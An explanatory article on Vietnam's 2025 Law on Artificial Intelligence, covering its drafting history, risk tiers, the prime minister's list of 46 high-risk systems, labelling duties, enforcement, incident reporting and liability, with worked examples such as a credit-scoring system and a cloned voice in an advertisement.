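# Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025)

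## What is Vietnam's AI law, and how was it made?

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), numbered 134/2025/QH15, is the country's first statute devoted to AI. The National Assembly, Vietnam's parliament, passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, puts duties on those who supply and use the riskier ones, and requires labels on some AI-generated content. It also promotes AI through state computing infrastructure, a development fund and supervised trials under lighter rules. Much of the practical detail came later, in the Government's Decree 142, which has applied since 1 May 2026, and the prime minister's Decision 33, which lists 46 high-risk AI systems and has applied since 15 August 2026.

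### Who and what the law covers

The law has 35 articles in eight chapters. In the English translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 1 sets the law's scope as the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems. Article 2 applies the law to Vietnamese and foreign parties that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. The law defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to include chatbots and credit-scoring models.

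The only general exemption is for AI activities that serve solely defence, security or cipher purposes (the state's own encryption service). Earlier drafts also exempted scientific research and in-house development, but the final text does not. The law therefore covers Vietnamese university laboratories, although most of its duties concern systems that someone supplies or uses.

Those duties depend on a party's role. When a hospital buys a tool for spotting tumours on X-rays, for example, the company that trained the underlying model and controls its data and parameters is the developer. The firm that sells the tool under its own brand is the provider, even if it bought the technology from someone else. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the tool in its professional work. A radiologist who reads the output is a user, and the patient whose treatment depends on it is an affected person.

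One party can hold several roles at once. If the hospital retrained the model on its own scans, it would also become a developer, and if it then offered the retrained model to other clinics under its own name, it would be a provider too. Someone who runs a symptom checker at home is only a user, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use.

In Vietnam, a law passed by the National Assembly ranks above a decree issued by the Government (the cabinet acting as a body), and a decree ranks above a decision of the prime minister. A lower document may add detail to a higher one but may not contradict it. This ranking matters more than usual for the AI Law because eighteen of its 35 articles end with a clause that leaves the detail to the Government. Article 13 separately puts the prime minister in charge of the list of high-risk systems. The prime minister can therefore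 add a type of system to that list without going back to the Assembly, but only the Assembly can change the definition of high risk. According to the state news agency's report on the vote, VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the drafters avoided fixed lists in the law so that it would not become obsolete.

### From one chapter to a separate law

Only six months earlier, on 14 June 2025, the Assembly had passed the Digital Technology Industry Law, which covered AI alongside semiconductors and digital assets, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Digital Technology Law* (2025). The Vietnamese news site VietNamNet reported that Article 44, in the law's AI chapter, required AI systems that deal directly with people to notify them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also required identifying marks on AI-generated products,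 but only those on a list that the Minister of Science and Technology had yet to issue. The chapter also set out seven principles, including fairness and controllable algorithms.

The Digital Technology Industry Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its AI chapter was in force for two months before Article 33 of the AI Law repealed it, along with four provisions elsewhere in the statute. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) notes that the AI Law replaced the entire earlier general framework for AI. The rest of the Digital Technology Industry Law stayed in force.

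The Government decided to start again well before the chapter had any chance to work. Baker McKenzie (2025), in an analysis of the first public draft, reported that the Government gave the Ministry of Science and Technology the task in late August 2025. It listed the reasons as protecting rights, ensuring security, raising competitiveness and closing gaps in existing laws. The National Assembly's newspaper, Đại biểu Nhân dân, reported in *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025) that the bill was also meant to turn Party and state policy on AI into law and to safeguard "digital sovereignty". These aims would fit almost any AI statute, so they help explain why the Government wanted a fuller law more than why it moved so quickly.

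And there was a hurry. The ministry published a draft in late September, about a month after receiving the task, and took comments until 20 October, the very day on which the Assembly's session opened. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released*, urged anyone affected to comment quickly, since the Assembly was due to pass the bill in that same session. The text also moved while people were commenting on it. Two revised versions date from inside the consultation period: one of 6 October, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), and one of 10 October, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). (The titles mean "Law on Artificial Intelligence" and "Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence". Both carry the Assembly's heading because a Vietnamese bill takes the form of the finished law.)

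### What changed between October and December

The Assembly sat from 20 October to 12 December, and its library holds two further drafts from the session, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025). By the time of the vote, the bill had shrunk from 56 articles to 35. The table compares the October drafts with the law as passed.

| Matter | Draft of 6 October | Draft of 10 October | AI Law as passed |
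|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56 articles | 56 articles | 35 articles |
| Risk levels | Four (Art. 10) | Four (Art. 10) | Three (Art. 9), plus a list of prohibited acts (Art. 7) |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Arts 21–23 | Arts 20–22 | None |
| National AI Commission | Yes, at least 30% of members from outside the state (Art. 7) | Yes, no minimum share (Art. 7) | None; the ministry leads (Art. 30) |
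| Fines linked to revenue | None | None | None; Government to set penalties (Art. 29) |
| Right to an explanation of high-risk decisions | Art. 11 | Art. 12 | None |
| Data storage inside Vietnam | For high-risk systems in critical sectors (Art. 30) | No such rule | No such rule, but listed applications must run on national infrastructure (Art. 16) |
| Liability insurance for high-risk systems | Encouraged (Art. 47) | Compulsory, or an equivalent guarantee (Art. 46) | Encouraged (Art. 14) |
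| Start | 1 January 2026, in phases (Art. 56) | 1 January 2026, in phases (Art. 56) | 1 March 2026, with time to adapt for older systems (Arts 34–35) |

The change from four risk levels to three was mostly a reorganization. The fourth level, "unacceptable risk", consisted of banned systems, and Article 7 of the final law keeps most of those bans as prohibited acts: harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, and fakes that endanger security or public order. However, the final law omits three named bans. The first covered AI meant to oppose the Vietnamese state, but its removal changes little because Article 7 still forbids using AI for anything that other laws prohibit. The second covered large face-recognition databases built by unlawfully scraping images from the internet or from surveillance cameras. Article 7 forbids collecting data for AI in breach of data-protection law, which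 should cover much of that. The third, which has no obvious replacement, covered social scoring, meaning ratings of people's trustworthiness that lead to unfair treatment in unrelated parts of life. A ban on real-time biometric identification in public places without safeguards was dropped earlier. Baker McKenzie found it in the September draft, but neither October draft lists it.

A larger change is that the law drops the draft's rules on general-purpose models, which are models, such as large language models, that other people can use to build many different applications. Under the draft of 6 October, anyone supplying one would have had to document how they trained and tested it, adopt a policy on intellectual property, and tell application builders about its limits. Models posing "systemic risk" would have carried heavier duties, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make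 the model misbehave) and incident reports. The Government would have set a threshold of training computation for identifying these models, and the proposed Commission could have designated others. The AI Law contains none of these rules and mentions general-purpose models only in Articles 16 and 18, as models for the state to build and sponsor. A company that trains a model and leaves others to bring it to market is a developer, whose main duties are to keep its systems safe and deal with incidents.

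The final law also entitles people affected by automated decisions to less information than both October drafts did. The drafts gave anyone affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to ask for a reasonable explanation, covering the input data, the method of processing and the grounds for the result. Article 14 of the final law instead requires providers and deployers to give users and affected people public information about how the system works in general. A patient could learn what the hospital's tumour-spotting tool does, but could not use this law to demand the reasons for a particular reading.

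On the National AI Commission, VietnamPlus reported that proposals for an "independent" committee had been scrapped in favour of central oversight under the Government, but did not name anyone who had asked for this. The body in the October drafts would have had little independence, since the prime minister would have chaired it and the ministry would have run its daily business. The one feature that pointed towards independence, the 30% of seats for members from outside the state, was dropped between 6 and 10 October. The more significant loss may be the job of settling overlaps of authority between ministries, which the later draft had also given the Commission.

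Revenue-linked fines were the shortest-lived proposal. The September draft allowed fines of a percentage of the previous year's global revenue for serious violations by large organisations, according to Baker McKenzie. The provision was gone by 6 October. Both October drafts and the final law refer instead to the ordinary rules on administrative penalties and leave the specifics to the Government.

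The AI Law took effect two months later than the drafts proposed, but it dropped their phased schedule for new systems. Under the drafts, bans would have applied from January 2027 and the full duties on high-risk systems from July 2027. Without those phases, the high-risk duties applied to new systems sixteen months earlier than planned, at least on paper, since the prime minister did not issue the list of high-risk systems until August 2026. The law keeps a grace period for systems already in operation, but it is shorter than the two years in the drafts.

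### The vote

Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung presented the bill, and on 10 December 429 of the 434 deputies taking part voted in favour. Press reports, including Hạ (2025) and VietNamNet, give this as 90.7%, but 429 out of 434 is 98.8%.

The percentage is a share of all deputies, including those absent. If 429 votes make up 90.7%, the Assembly has 473 members, and two other votes that day imply the same total. VietnamPlus reported the 434 votes for a cybersecurity law as 91.75% of all deputies, and the State Bank of Vietnam's *Quốc hội thông qua Luật Bảo hiểm tiền gửi (sửa đổi)* (2025) reported 448 votes out of 449 for the deposit insurance law as 94.71%. Five deputies who took part in the vote on the AI Law did not support it, and about 39 did not take part.

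According to the account of the bill that accompanied the minister's report to the Assembly, the bill's strict safeguards for high-risk systems drew on the European Union and South Korea, and its support for the industry resembled Japan's approach. VietnamPlus also reported that the drafting followed a scheme in which data management governs what goes into AI, legal and ethical rules govern its use, and accountability governs what comes out.

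### The promotional half

Ten of the law's 35 articles, Articles 16 to 25, are about building an AI industry. The main measure is national AI infrastructure. Under Article 16 of VGP's text, the state is to invest in computing capacity, shared data, platforms for training and testing, and its own models, including large language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. It is to offer these as a public service to researchers, start-ups and state bodies. Private companies may also build parts of the infrastructure. Article 17 adds a national database for training and testing AI, with some data open to everyone, some open on conditions and some for sale.

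Besides offering help, Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on the national infrastructure if they are on a list that the prime minister issues. If that list becomes long enough, the requirement could restrict foreign suppliers about as much as the data-storage rule that the drafters removed in October.

Article 22 sets up a National AI Development Fund, a non-profit state fund outside the regular budget. Its money comes from the state budget and from domestic and foreign contributors, though the law does not specify an amount. The fund may spend on infrastructure, core technology, AI companies and training. It differs from ordinary public spending in that its rules allow for some projects to fail, and it can release money as a project progresses instead of by fiscal year.

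Article 25 offers support vouchers to start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, scientific organisations and research groups with a feasible project. Holders can spend them on computing time, shared data, Vietnamese language models, testing platforms and technical advice. The article also lowers the cost of complying with the law for start-ups and smaller firms by helping them pay for conformity assessments, the checks that a high-risk system must pass before use, and by giving them free model documents and self-assessment tools. The law leaves the Government to decide how much a voucher is worth and exactly who qualifies.

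The last instrument is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new system with some rules relaxed. Article 21 gives applicants a fast-track procedure. It also allows, but does not require, authorities to recognise the trial's results as a conformity assessment or use them to reduce other duties.

At a press conference, Trần Anh Tú, deputy director of the ministry's department for digital technology and AI, explained that a sandbox certificate is valid only within the trial and gives no automatic right to deploy the system afterwards. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reported his remarks on 2 October. A company could therefore complete a trial of a medical chatbot and still have to meet the law's normal requirements before launching it.

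Decree 142 sets the procedure. The applicant deals with a provincial People's Committee (the local executive), a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security, depending on the case. The certificate specifies where, for how long and on what scale the trial may run, which legal requirements are relaxed, and when the authority may suspend or stop the trial. A different statute, the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, governs protection from liability. Viet Nam News reported that participants must still keep to the approved scope and conditions, and that taking part does not free them from all liability.

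## Which AI systems count as risky, and what must their providers and deployers do?

Most duties under the AI Law depend on a system's risk level, and Article 9 sets out three levels. A system is high-risk if it could significantly harm life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people or organisations, the public interest or national security. It is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

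The medium level covers systems that could deceive people, not systems that are somewhat less dangerous than high-risk ones. A system that could injure someone is therefore classed as low risk if it falls outside the high level and nobody would mistake it for a person. This makes the definition of high risk very important, and the implementing rules keep it narrow.

### Acts that the law bans outright

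Article 7 bans certain acts whatever the system's risk level. In VGP's translation, nobody may develop, supply or use AI to deceive others by imitating real people or events, if the deception is intentional and systematic and causes serious harm. The article also bans using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, such as children, elderly people and ethnic minorities, so as to harm them or others. False content that threatens national security or public order only has to be capable of causing serious harm to be banned, so a fabricated video of a riot could break the law even if nobody acted on it.

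These bans depend mostly on what someone uses AI for and what harm could follow, and none rules out a type of technology. A film studio may clone a consenting actor's voice to dub a film, but a gang may not use the same software to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. So an inspector will often be unable to tell from a product alone whether it breaches Article 7.

The article also forbids disabling human control over a system, hiding information that the law requires, removing mandatory labels, and using research or testing as a cover for illegal acts.

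### How providers classify their systems

Providers must classify their own systems before putting them into use. Article 6 of Decree 142 makes them legally responsible for the accuracy of the result, according to the text given in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column in the newspaper Lao Động. The duty to classify covers AI systems but not AI models, unless a model forms part of a particular system. For example, a company that trains a language model does not have to classify the model, but a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on it must classify the chatbot.

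The provider first checks the system against the prime minister's list in Decision 33. If the system matches an entry, it is high-risk. Otherwise, the provider considers whether people might be confused, influenced or manipulated because they do not recognise the system or its output as AI. If so, the system is medium-risk unless an exclusion applies.

In *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Atsumi & Sakai describes that test as broad and not clearly defined. It suggests looking at whether the system imitates people, interacts directly with users, or provides services or content directly to the public. It is also unclear how to treat a chatbot that announces that it is AI. Its provider could argue that nobody will be confused, but the test covers systems *capable* of confusing people, so a cautious provider would probably treat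 the chatbot as medium-risk.

Decree 142 excludes some systems from the high level in Article 8 and some from the medium level in Article 9. Another law firm's summary, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), gives the excluded types together:

- systems for internal use
- office-support tools
- technical editing applications
- certain back-end processing systems
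- systems for art, games, films and other creative work

Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* describes further limits on the exclusions from the medium risk level. An editing tool is excluded only if it creates no new content and does not alter the subject's identity. A system that does not deal directly with the public is excluded only if its content also does not reach the public through a third party or an intermediary platform. A company that uses AI to draft internal memos could rely on the second exclusion, but an agency that uses AI to write advertisements for its clients to publish could not.

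A provider that cannot decide on its system's risk level may send its technical documents to the Ministry of Science and Technology and ask for guidance. The ministry also provides an optional electronic self-classification tool.

The process ends there for a low-risk system. The provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system must prepare a classification dossier. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the dossier describes the system, its purpose, where and on whom it will be used, its main input data and the measures for managing risk. The provider may use equivalent international technical documents. If the system handles personal data, an impact assessment prepared under data-protection law can replace the dossier or form part of it.

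The provider then notifies the ministry of the classification through the AI portal, which had not yet launched when Tilleke & Gibbins wrote in June 2026. The portal is to generate an identification code and an electronic confirmation automatically, so a provider that files a notice can receive a code without any official having checked the classification.

Under Article 10, authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random checks or assessments by independent organisations, and check low-risk systems mainly after incidents or complaints. If they find a wrong or dishonest classification, they can order the provider to reclassify the system or temporarily suspend its use.

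A deployer inherits the provider's classification. If the deployer modifies the system, connects it to something else or changes its function in a way that creates new or higher risks, the deployer must work with the provider to reclassify the system. The provider must also reconsider the classification when a significant change alters the system's risks, when a serious incident reveals a higher risk than expected, or when new rules or an authority require it.

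### What is on the high-risk list

Article 9 defines high-risk systems broadly, but Article 6 of Decree 142 limits the category to systems that the prime minister has listed. A system in one of the listed sectors is high-risk only if it also meets the specific description and conditions in the appendix to Decision 33, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

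LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives an English text of the appendix. The table shows the number of entries in the appendix, including those that apply only when no human approves, reviews or supervises what the system does.

| Sector | Entries | Apply only without human approval, review or supervision | Require outside certification |
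|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 26 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Education | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Health | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Court proceedings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **46** | **32** | **6** |

Twenty-five of the transport entries, more than half of the list, concern aircraft or airports. They include systems that keep aircraft apart in flight, close runways or ground planes, as well as more routine ones that allocate boarding gates or determine how much fuel to load. The other transport entries include self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and the control of tunnels and bridges.

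The list also covers systems that mark official exams, monitor pupils' faces or gaze, operate on patients, or carry out high-value bank transactions. Several entries on ethnic affairs concern decisions about who receives state support. Another covers systems that infer people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them, including inspections and enforcement. Decision 33 requires outside certification of these systems, but neither it nor Article 7 bans the practice by name.

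For 32 entries, a provider or deployer can keep a system off the list by having a person approve, review or supervise its work. One further entry, on buildings that obstruct flight paths, applies only if the authorities act on the system's findings without an on-site inspection. The remaining 13 have no such condition, so a system whose exam marks count as official results in the national education system is high-risk even if a teacher reviews the marks.

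It is unclear how much human review keeps a system off the high-risk list. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes many entries as covering only systems that work without "meaningful human review", but the entries do not use the word "meaningful". Several refer to "independent" approval or review, which the decision does not define. A system might therefore stay off the list even if the official reviewing its recommendations accepts hundreds a day with barely a glance.

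The closed list also leaves out systems that seem to fit Article 9's definition. A tool that spots tumours on X-rays could miss a cancer, which would be a significant harm to health, but both health entries concern surgical or treatment robots. This makes the tool low-risk under Decree 142, so its patients do not benefit from Article 14's requirement to publish information about high-risk systems. The list also omits software that screens job applicants.

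One could argue that such systems are high-risk under Article 9 whatever the list contains, because a law ranks above a decree. But the law itself leaves the details to the Government and the list to the prime minister, which weakens that argument. Tilleke & Gibbins treat the list as decisive and state that only the systems on it carry the heavier duties.

A closed list makes the law easier to follow, because a company can compare its product with 46 descriptions instead of guessing what counts as "significant harm". But a new and dangerous kind of system stays outside the high-risk level until the prime minister adds it to the list. Under Article 6 of the law, ministries must also set safety requirements for AI in their own sectors, so the Ministry of Health could regulate diagnostic tools even if they are never added to the list.

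### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 14 divides duties between the provider, who knows how the system works, and the deployer, who sees what it does in practice. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* describes the more detailed rules in Article 15 of Decree 142.

The provider must set up a risk-management system and keep it up to date. It must identify risks to people's rights, safety, security or the public interest, and take measures to prevent or limit them. It must also ensure that training and testing data are of good quality, suitable and representative, though only "within the necessary scope". The provider must keep technical documents and logs for assessments and inspections, and tell deployers what the system is for, how to use it safely and which risks remain.

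The deployer must use the system only for its stated purpose and within its limits. It must monitor the system for errors and new risks, protect the data, and make sure people can intervene. If it finds a risk of serious damage, it must do what it can to reduce the risk and notify the provider and the authorities. Users have lighter duties. They must follow the operating instructions, avoid unauthorised changes and report incidents to the deployer.

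Human oversight in Article 14 means that people can supervise the system and step in. They do not have to approve each decision, so the requirement is compatible with most entries, which cover systems that act without human approval. For example, a system that controls traffic lights can change them by itself, provided that staff can watch what it is doing and take over.

Providers and deployers must publish general information and risk warnings, and must explain the system to the authorities when necessary for an inspection. Neither has to disclose source code, detailed algorithms, model parameters or business secrets. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 also generally exempts providers from disclosing raw training data, and limits what they must disclose to information they lawfully hold and control. The latter limit protects companies that build on someone else's model and cannot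 see inside it. But these disclosure limits also make some duties hard to verify. For example, an official who cannot see the training data has to rely largely on the provider's account of whether the data are representative.

### Conformity assessment and foreign providers

The conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Article 14. The law firm VCI Legal describes the procedure in *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). The provider classifies the system and prepares initial technical documents, then either assesses the system itself or has an assessment organisation do so. The provider publishes the results on the AI portal and continues to monitor the system's risks. An incident or a significant change to the system's functions or data sources may require a new assessment.

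For 40 of the 46 entries, the provider may choose between assessing the system itself and hiring a registered or recognised organisation. It remains responsible for the result either way. The other six require certification by an outside organisation:

- systems that make final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic-policy support
- systems that stop or recover benefits on suspicion of fraud
- systems that distribute budget funds or policy support automatically
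- systems that classify people by ethnicity, belief or religion for administrative measures
- robots that treat patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment
- large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases

The AI Law does not require outside certification for any transport system. A company whose system clears aircraft to land without a controller's approval could therefore assess that system itself. The system might still need separate approval under aviation rules, since Viet An Law notes that products containing AI must also comply with the laws for their sector.

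In May 2026, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations, if any, were officially licensed to assess AI systems. A shortage of licensed assessors would matter most for the six types of system above, whose providers cannot use self-assessment instead of outside certification.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Decision 33 requires certification for very few systems, so this stricter rule should affect few foreign companies. Makers of treatment robots are the clearest example, because the other five entries concern work for the state or the courts.

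Tilleke & Gibbins point out that Decree 142 does not clarify how the local-presence requirement applies to cross-border services. Atsumi & Sakai question whether the decree applies at all to an overseas company that supplies Vietnamese customers directly, or to a system that a foreign parent company runs inside its Vietnamese subsidiary.

### Lighter duties at medium and low risk

Under Article 15, providers and deployers of medium-risk systems must mainly disclose the use of AI through notices and labels. They must also answer the authorities' questions during an inspection. The provider may have to explain the system's purpose, general operation, main input data and safety measures, but without disclosing source code or secrets. Apart from the dossier and the notification, the provider has little to do before launch. It does not need a conformity assessment or the full risk-management system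 that Decree 142 requires for high-risk systems.

Providers and deployers of low-risk systems have to account for those systems only when there are signs that the law has been broken or someone's lawful rights or interests have been affected. The law encourages, but does not require, them to publish basic information and follow technical standards. General duties still apply, including those on labelling and incidents.

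### An example: credit scoring

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that a software company sells under its own brand. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. A loan officer looks at the score and the application, then decides whether to approve the loan.

The system is not high-risk when used this way. The entry on credit decisions applies only if the system makes the final decision, the bank acts on it without a credit officer's independent approval, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank, Vietnam's central bank. Here the officer makes the decision. The system is unlikely to be medium-risk either, because the officer knows that the score comes from software and applicants never interact with the software. The software company must still classify the system, but it does not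 need to prepare a dossier, notify the ministry or carry out a conformity assessment.

The bank then decides to let the system approve or reject loans above the threshold by itself. This change raises the risk level, so the bank must work with the software company to reclassify the system as high-risk. The company must prepare a dossier, notify the ministry and receive an identification code. It must also complete a conformity assessment before the bank uses the system this way. Credit decisions are among the 40 entries that allow self-assessment, so the company can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside organisation.

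Other duties continue for as long as the bank uses the system. The software company has to manage the system's risks, for example by checking whether the training data include enough people with short credit histories. It must also keep records and make sure bank staff can intervene. The bank has to watch for problems, such as a sudden rise in rejections in one province, and have staff ready to step in. Both must provide general information about how the system works. If the software company is foreign, it needs a contact point in Vietnam, but the law does not require an office or authorised representative there.

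The threshold applies to the size of each loan, and the entry does not limit the number of decisions. The bank could let the system reject thousands of applications for smaller loans without making it high-risk.

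## What must be labelled, who enforces the law, and when do its duties begin?

Labelling duties do not depend on a system's risk level. For example, the output of a low-risk system for making films may still need a label. Article 11 of the AI Law requires providers to build signals into the system and its output, and deployers to inform the public.

### What providers and deployers must do

If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on audio, images and video, which software can detect even if people cannot see or hear it. Article 11 requires this mark only on content that AI generates, but Decree 142 extends the duty to content that AI edits.

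The decree lets providers choose the technique. Tilleke & Gibbins list metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound), digital signatures and other ways of verifying where content came from. VCI Legal also mentions watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself, and fingerprints, which let software match a file to a stored record. The choice affects how durable the mark is. For example, a screenshot loses the metadata but can keep a good watermark. Neither firm mentions a minimum standard for durability.

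Deployers must clearly notify the public when they publish AI-generated or AI-edited content that could mislead people about whether a person or event is real. This rule covers text as well as audio, images and video. A stricter rule requires an easily recognisable label on audio, images and video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice, or recreate real events. For example, a news site must notify its readers if it publishes a misleadingly realistic AI-written account of a flood, but it must label an AI-generated video of the same flood.

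MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) notes that deployers may decide what their labels look like, while the Ministry of Science and Technology is to provide technical guidance. According to Viet An Law, the decree exempts deployers from visible labelling in four cases:

- technical editing that improves quality without changing the content's nature or context
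- correcting, summarising or translating text without distorting it
- content that circulates only within an organisation
- research and testing in a controlled setting, without supplying the market

The labelling rules also cover films, art and other creative works, but the labels must not interfere with the display, performance or enjoyment of the work. A film that recreates a dead actor's face could presumably carry the label in its credits instead of across every scene.

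The disclosure rule applies only to deployers, and people who use AI privately are not deployers. Someone who posts a fake video of a neighbour as a joke does not breach the rule, though the video might break Article 7 or the separate rules on false information. Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content* describes the rule too broadly, as applying to organisations and individuals that use AI systems.

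### An example: a cloned voice in an advertisement

Suppose an advertising agency makes an online advertisement for a soft drink. It clones a famous singer's voice, with her consent, using a service that a software company sells under its own brand.

The software company is the provider, so it must make sure the audio file carries a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark. The agency, as the deployer, must add a label listeners will notice, perhaps a caption or a spoken line saying that AI produced the voice. The singer's consent makes the cloning lawful but does not remove the need for a label, since the audience could still believe she recorded the advertisement.

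If the agency had only removed background hiss from a real recording of the singer, the exemption for technical editing would apply. The agency would also need no label if it played the cloned voice only to its own staff.

Having both a caption and a watermark helps most once the agency no longer controls the advertisement. If someone crops out the caption and reposts the clip, listeners lose the warning, but a platform or journalist with the right software could still detect the watermark. Article 7 bans removing mandatory labels, although it may be difficult to find out who removed them.

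### Which authorities are responsible

The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on AI nationwide and answers to the Government. Other ministries supervise AI within their own fields, and provincial People's Committees do so within their provinces. The law does not include the proposed National AI Commission, and Article 30 names no separate body to settle disagreements between these authorities.

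The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has a smaller role under the AI Law itself. It approves sandbox trials at the highest of three levels, which VCI Legal describes as covering trials with high data or security risks. These include trials that process sensitive personal data or state secrets, or connect directly to information systems critical to national security. At the two lower levels, People's Committees handle trials within a single province, and ministries handle those that span several.

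The ministry has more influence in related areas of law. It proposed the 2026 decree on fines for cybersecurity and personal data violations, and also the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 328/2026/ND-CP prevention and combat of fake news and false information* (2026), which cites the AI Law as one of its legal bases. The police may therefore contact a company that uses AI to spread false information before the Ministry of Science and Technology does.

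State agencies also have duties when they use AI themselves. Under Article 27, an official remains responsible for a decision even if an AI system recommended it. An agency that operates a high-risk system, or another system with a significant effect on human rights, social equality or public interests, must write an impact assessment and publish it, leaving out secrets and personal data. Article 27 does not itself require anyone outside the agency to check the assessment. State agencies must also follow the Minister of Science and Technology's national AI ethics framework, which is voluntary for companies.

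### The AI portal

The AI portal opened on 28 August 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The law had been in force for almost six months by then.

Providers use the portal to notify the ministry of a system's classification, report serious incidents and apply for sandbox trials. They can fill in a form or have their software send the information automatically. The portal also publishes assessment results and the outcomes of violation cases, and links companies to shared data and support programmes. Systems that serve the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security agencies are exempt from publication.

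The portal's late opening made at least one deadline impossible to meet as written. Viet An Law reports that companies with systems in operation before 1 March 2026 had to file a notice and a transition plan on the portal by 30 June, about two months before it opened. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that the authorities had not announced a formal alternative way to file. Punishing a company for missing that deadline would be hard to justify, but companies that still have not filed have been able to do so since late August.

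### Inspections and incidents

How closely the authorities supervise a system depends on its risk level. In any inspection, however, Article 28 requires the people and organisations being inspected to hand over technical documents, system logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or incident, or to decide who is liable.

Inspectors can request raw training data, which providers generally do not have to include in a classification dossier. For example, an inspector investigating a biased exam-marking system could ask for the data used to train it. Under Article 31, such requests must be necessary and proportionate, and officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

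The incident rules apply at every risk level. The law defines a serious incident as one that causes or poses a risk of causing significant harm, for example to life, property, cybersecurity or the environment. Viet An Law's summary of Decree 142 lists only events that have already had serious consequences, such as a death, significant property damage or severe disruption to public services. If the decree covers only these events, near misses might not need a formal report, even though the law's definition includes them.

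When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. The provider must also send a preliminary report through the portal. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer must send it. The report is due within 72 hours for an emergency or a loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. Within 15 days of the preliminary report, the company must then report how it fixed the problem.

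The 72 hours start when the company confirms the incident, which it must do as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. For example, if a provider confirms at noon on Monday that one of its treatment robots has gone out of control and injured a patient, its preliminary report is due by noon on Thursday.

MLex and VCI Legal say the 72-hour limit applies to serious incidents in general, so a cautious company would report every serious incident within 72 hours. MLex found the final deadlines looser than those in earlier drafts. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault. The company must also preserve its logs and file any separate reports that cybersecurity or data-protection law requires.

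Authorities can order a company to suspend, recall or reassess a system after an incident. They do not need a schedule of fines to use these powers.

### Who compensates victims

Article 29 makes the deployer of a high-risk system liable for harm the system causes, even if the deployer followed the rules. If a hospital operates a treatment robot correctly but the robot injures a patient, the hospital must compensate the patient. The patient does not have to work out whether the software, the data or the machine was at fault. The hospital may then ask the provider, the developer or another party to repay it.

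That second step is subject to any agreement between the parties. A hospital that signed a contract limiting the manufacturer's liability might have to bear most of the cost. Because the law encourages insurance but does not require it, whether the patient is compensated also depends on the hospital's ability to pay.

The deployer is exempt from liability if the harm was entirely the victim's own intentional fault. It is also exempt if the harm resulted from force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control, such as an earthquake) or occurred in a state of emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. If a hacker caused the harm, the hacker is liable. A deployer or provider whose fault let the hacker in shares that liability.

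This rule covers only high-risk systems, so Decision 33's narrow list also limits who has the stronger right to compensation. If an unlisted X-ray tool misses a patient's cancer, the patient must rely on ordinary civil law. For most entries on the list, a system is not high-risk if a person reviews its work, so its victims lose the stronger right too. This gives companies another reason to add a human reviewer, even one who does little.

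### Which fines apply

Article 29 leaves the Government to set administrative penalties. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a decree setting fines for breaches of the AI Law itself. Serious violations can still lead to criminal prosecution, but officials have no obvious scale for fining a provider that, for example, fails to notify the ministry of a medium-risk system.

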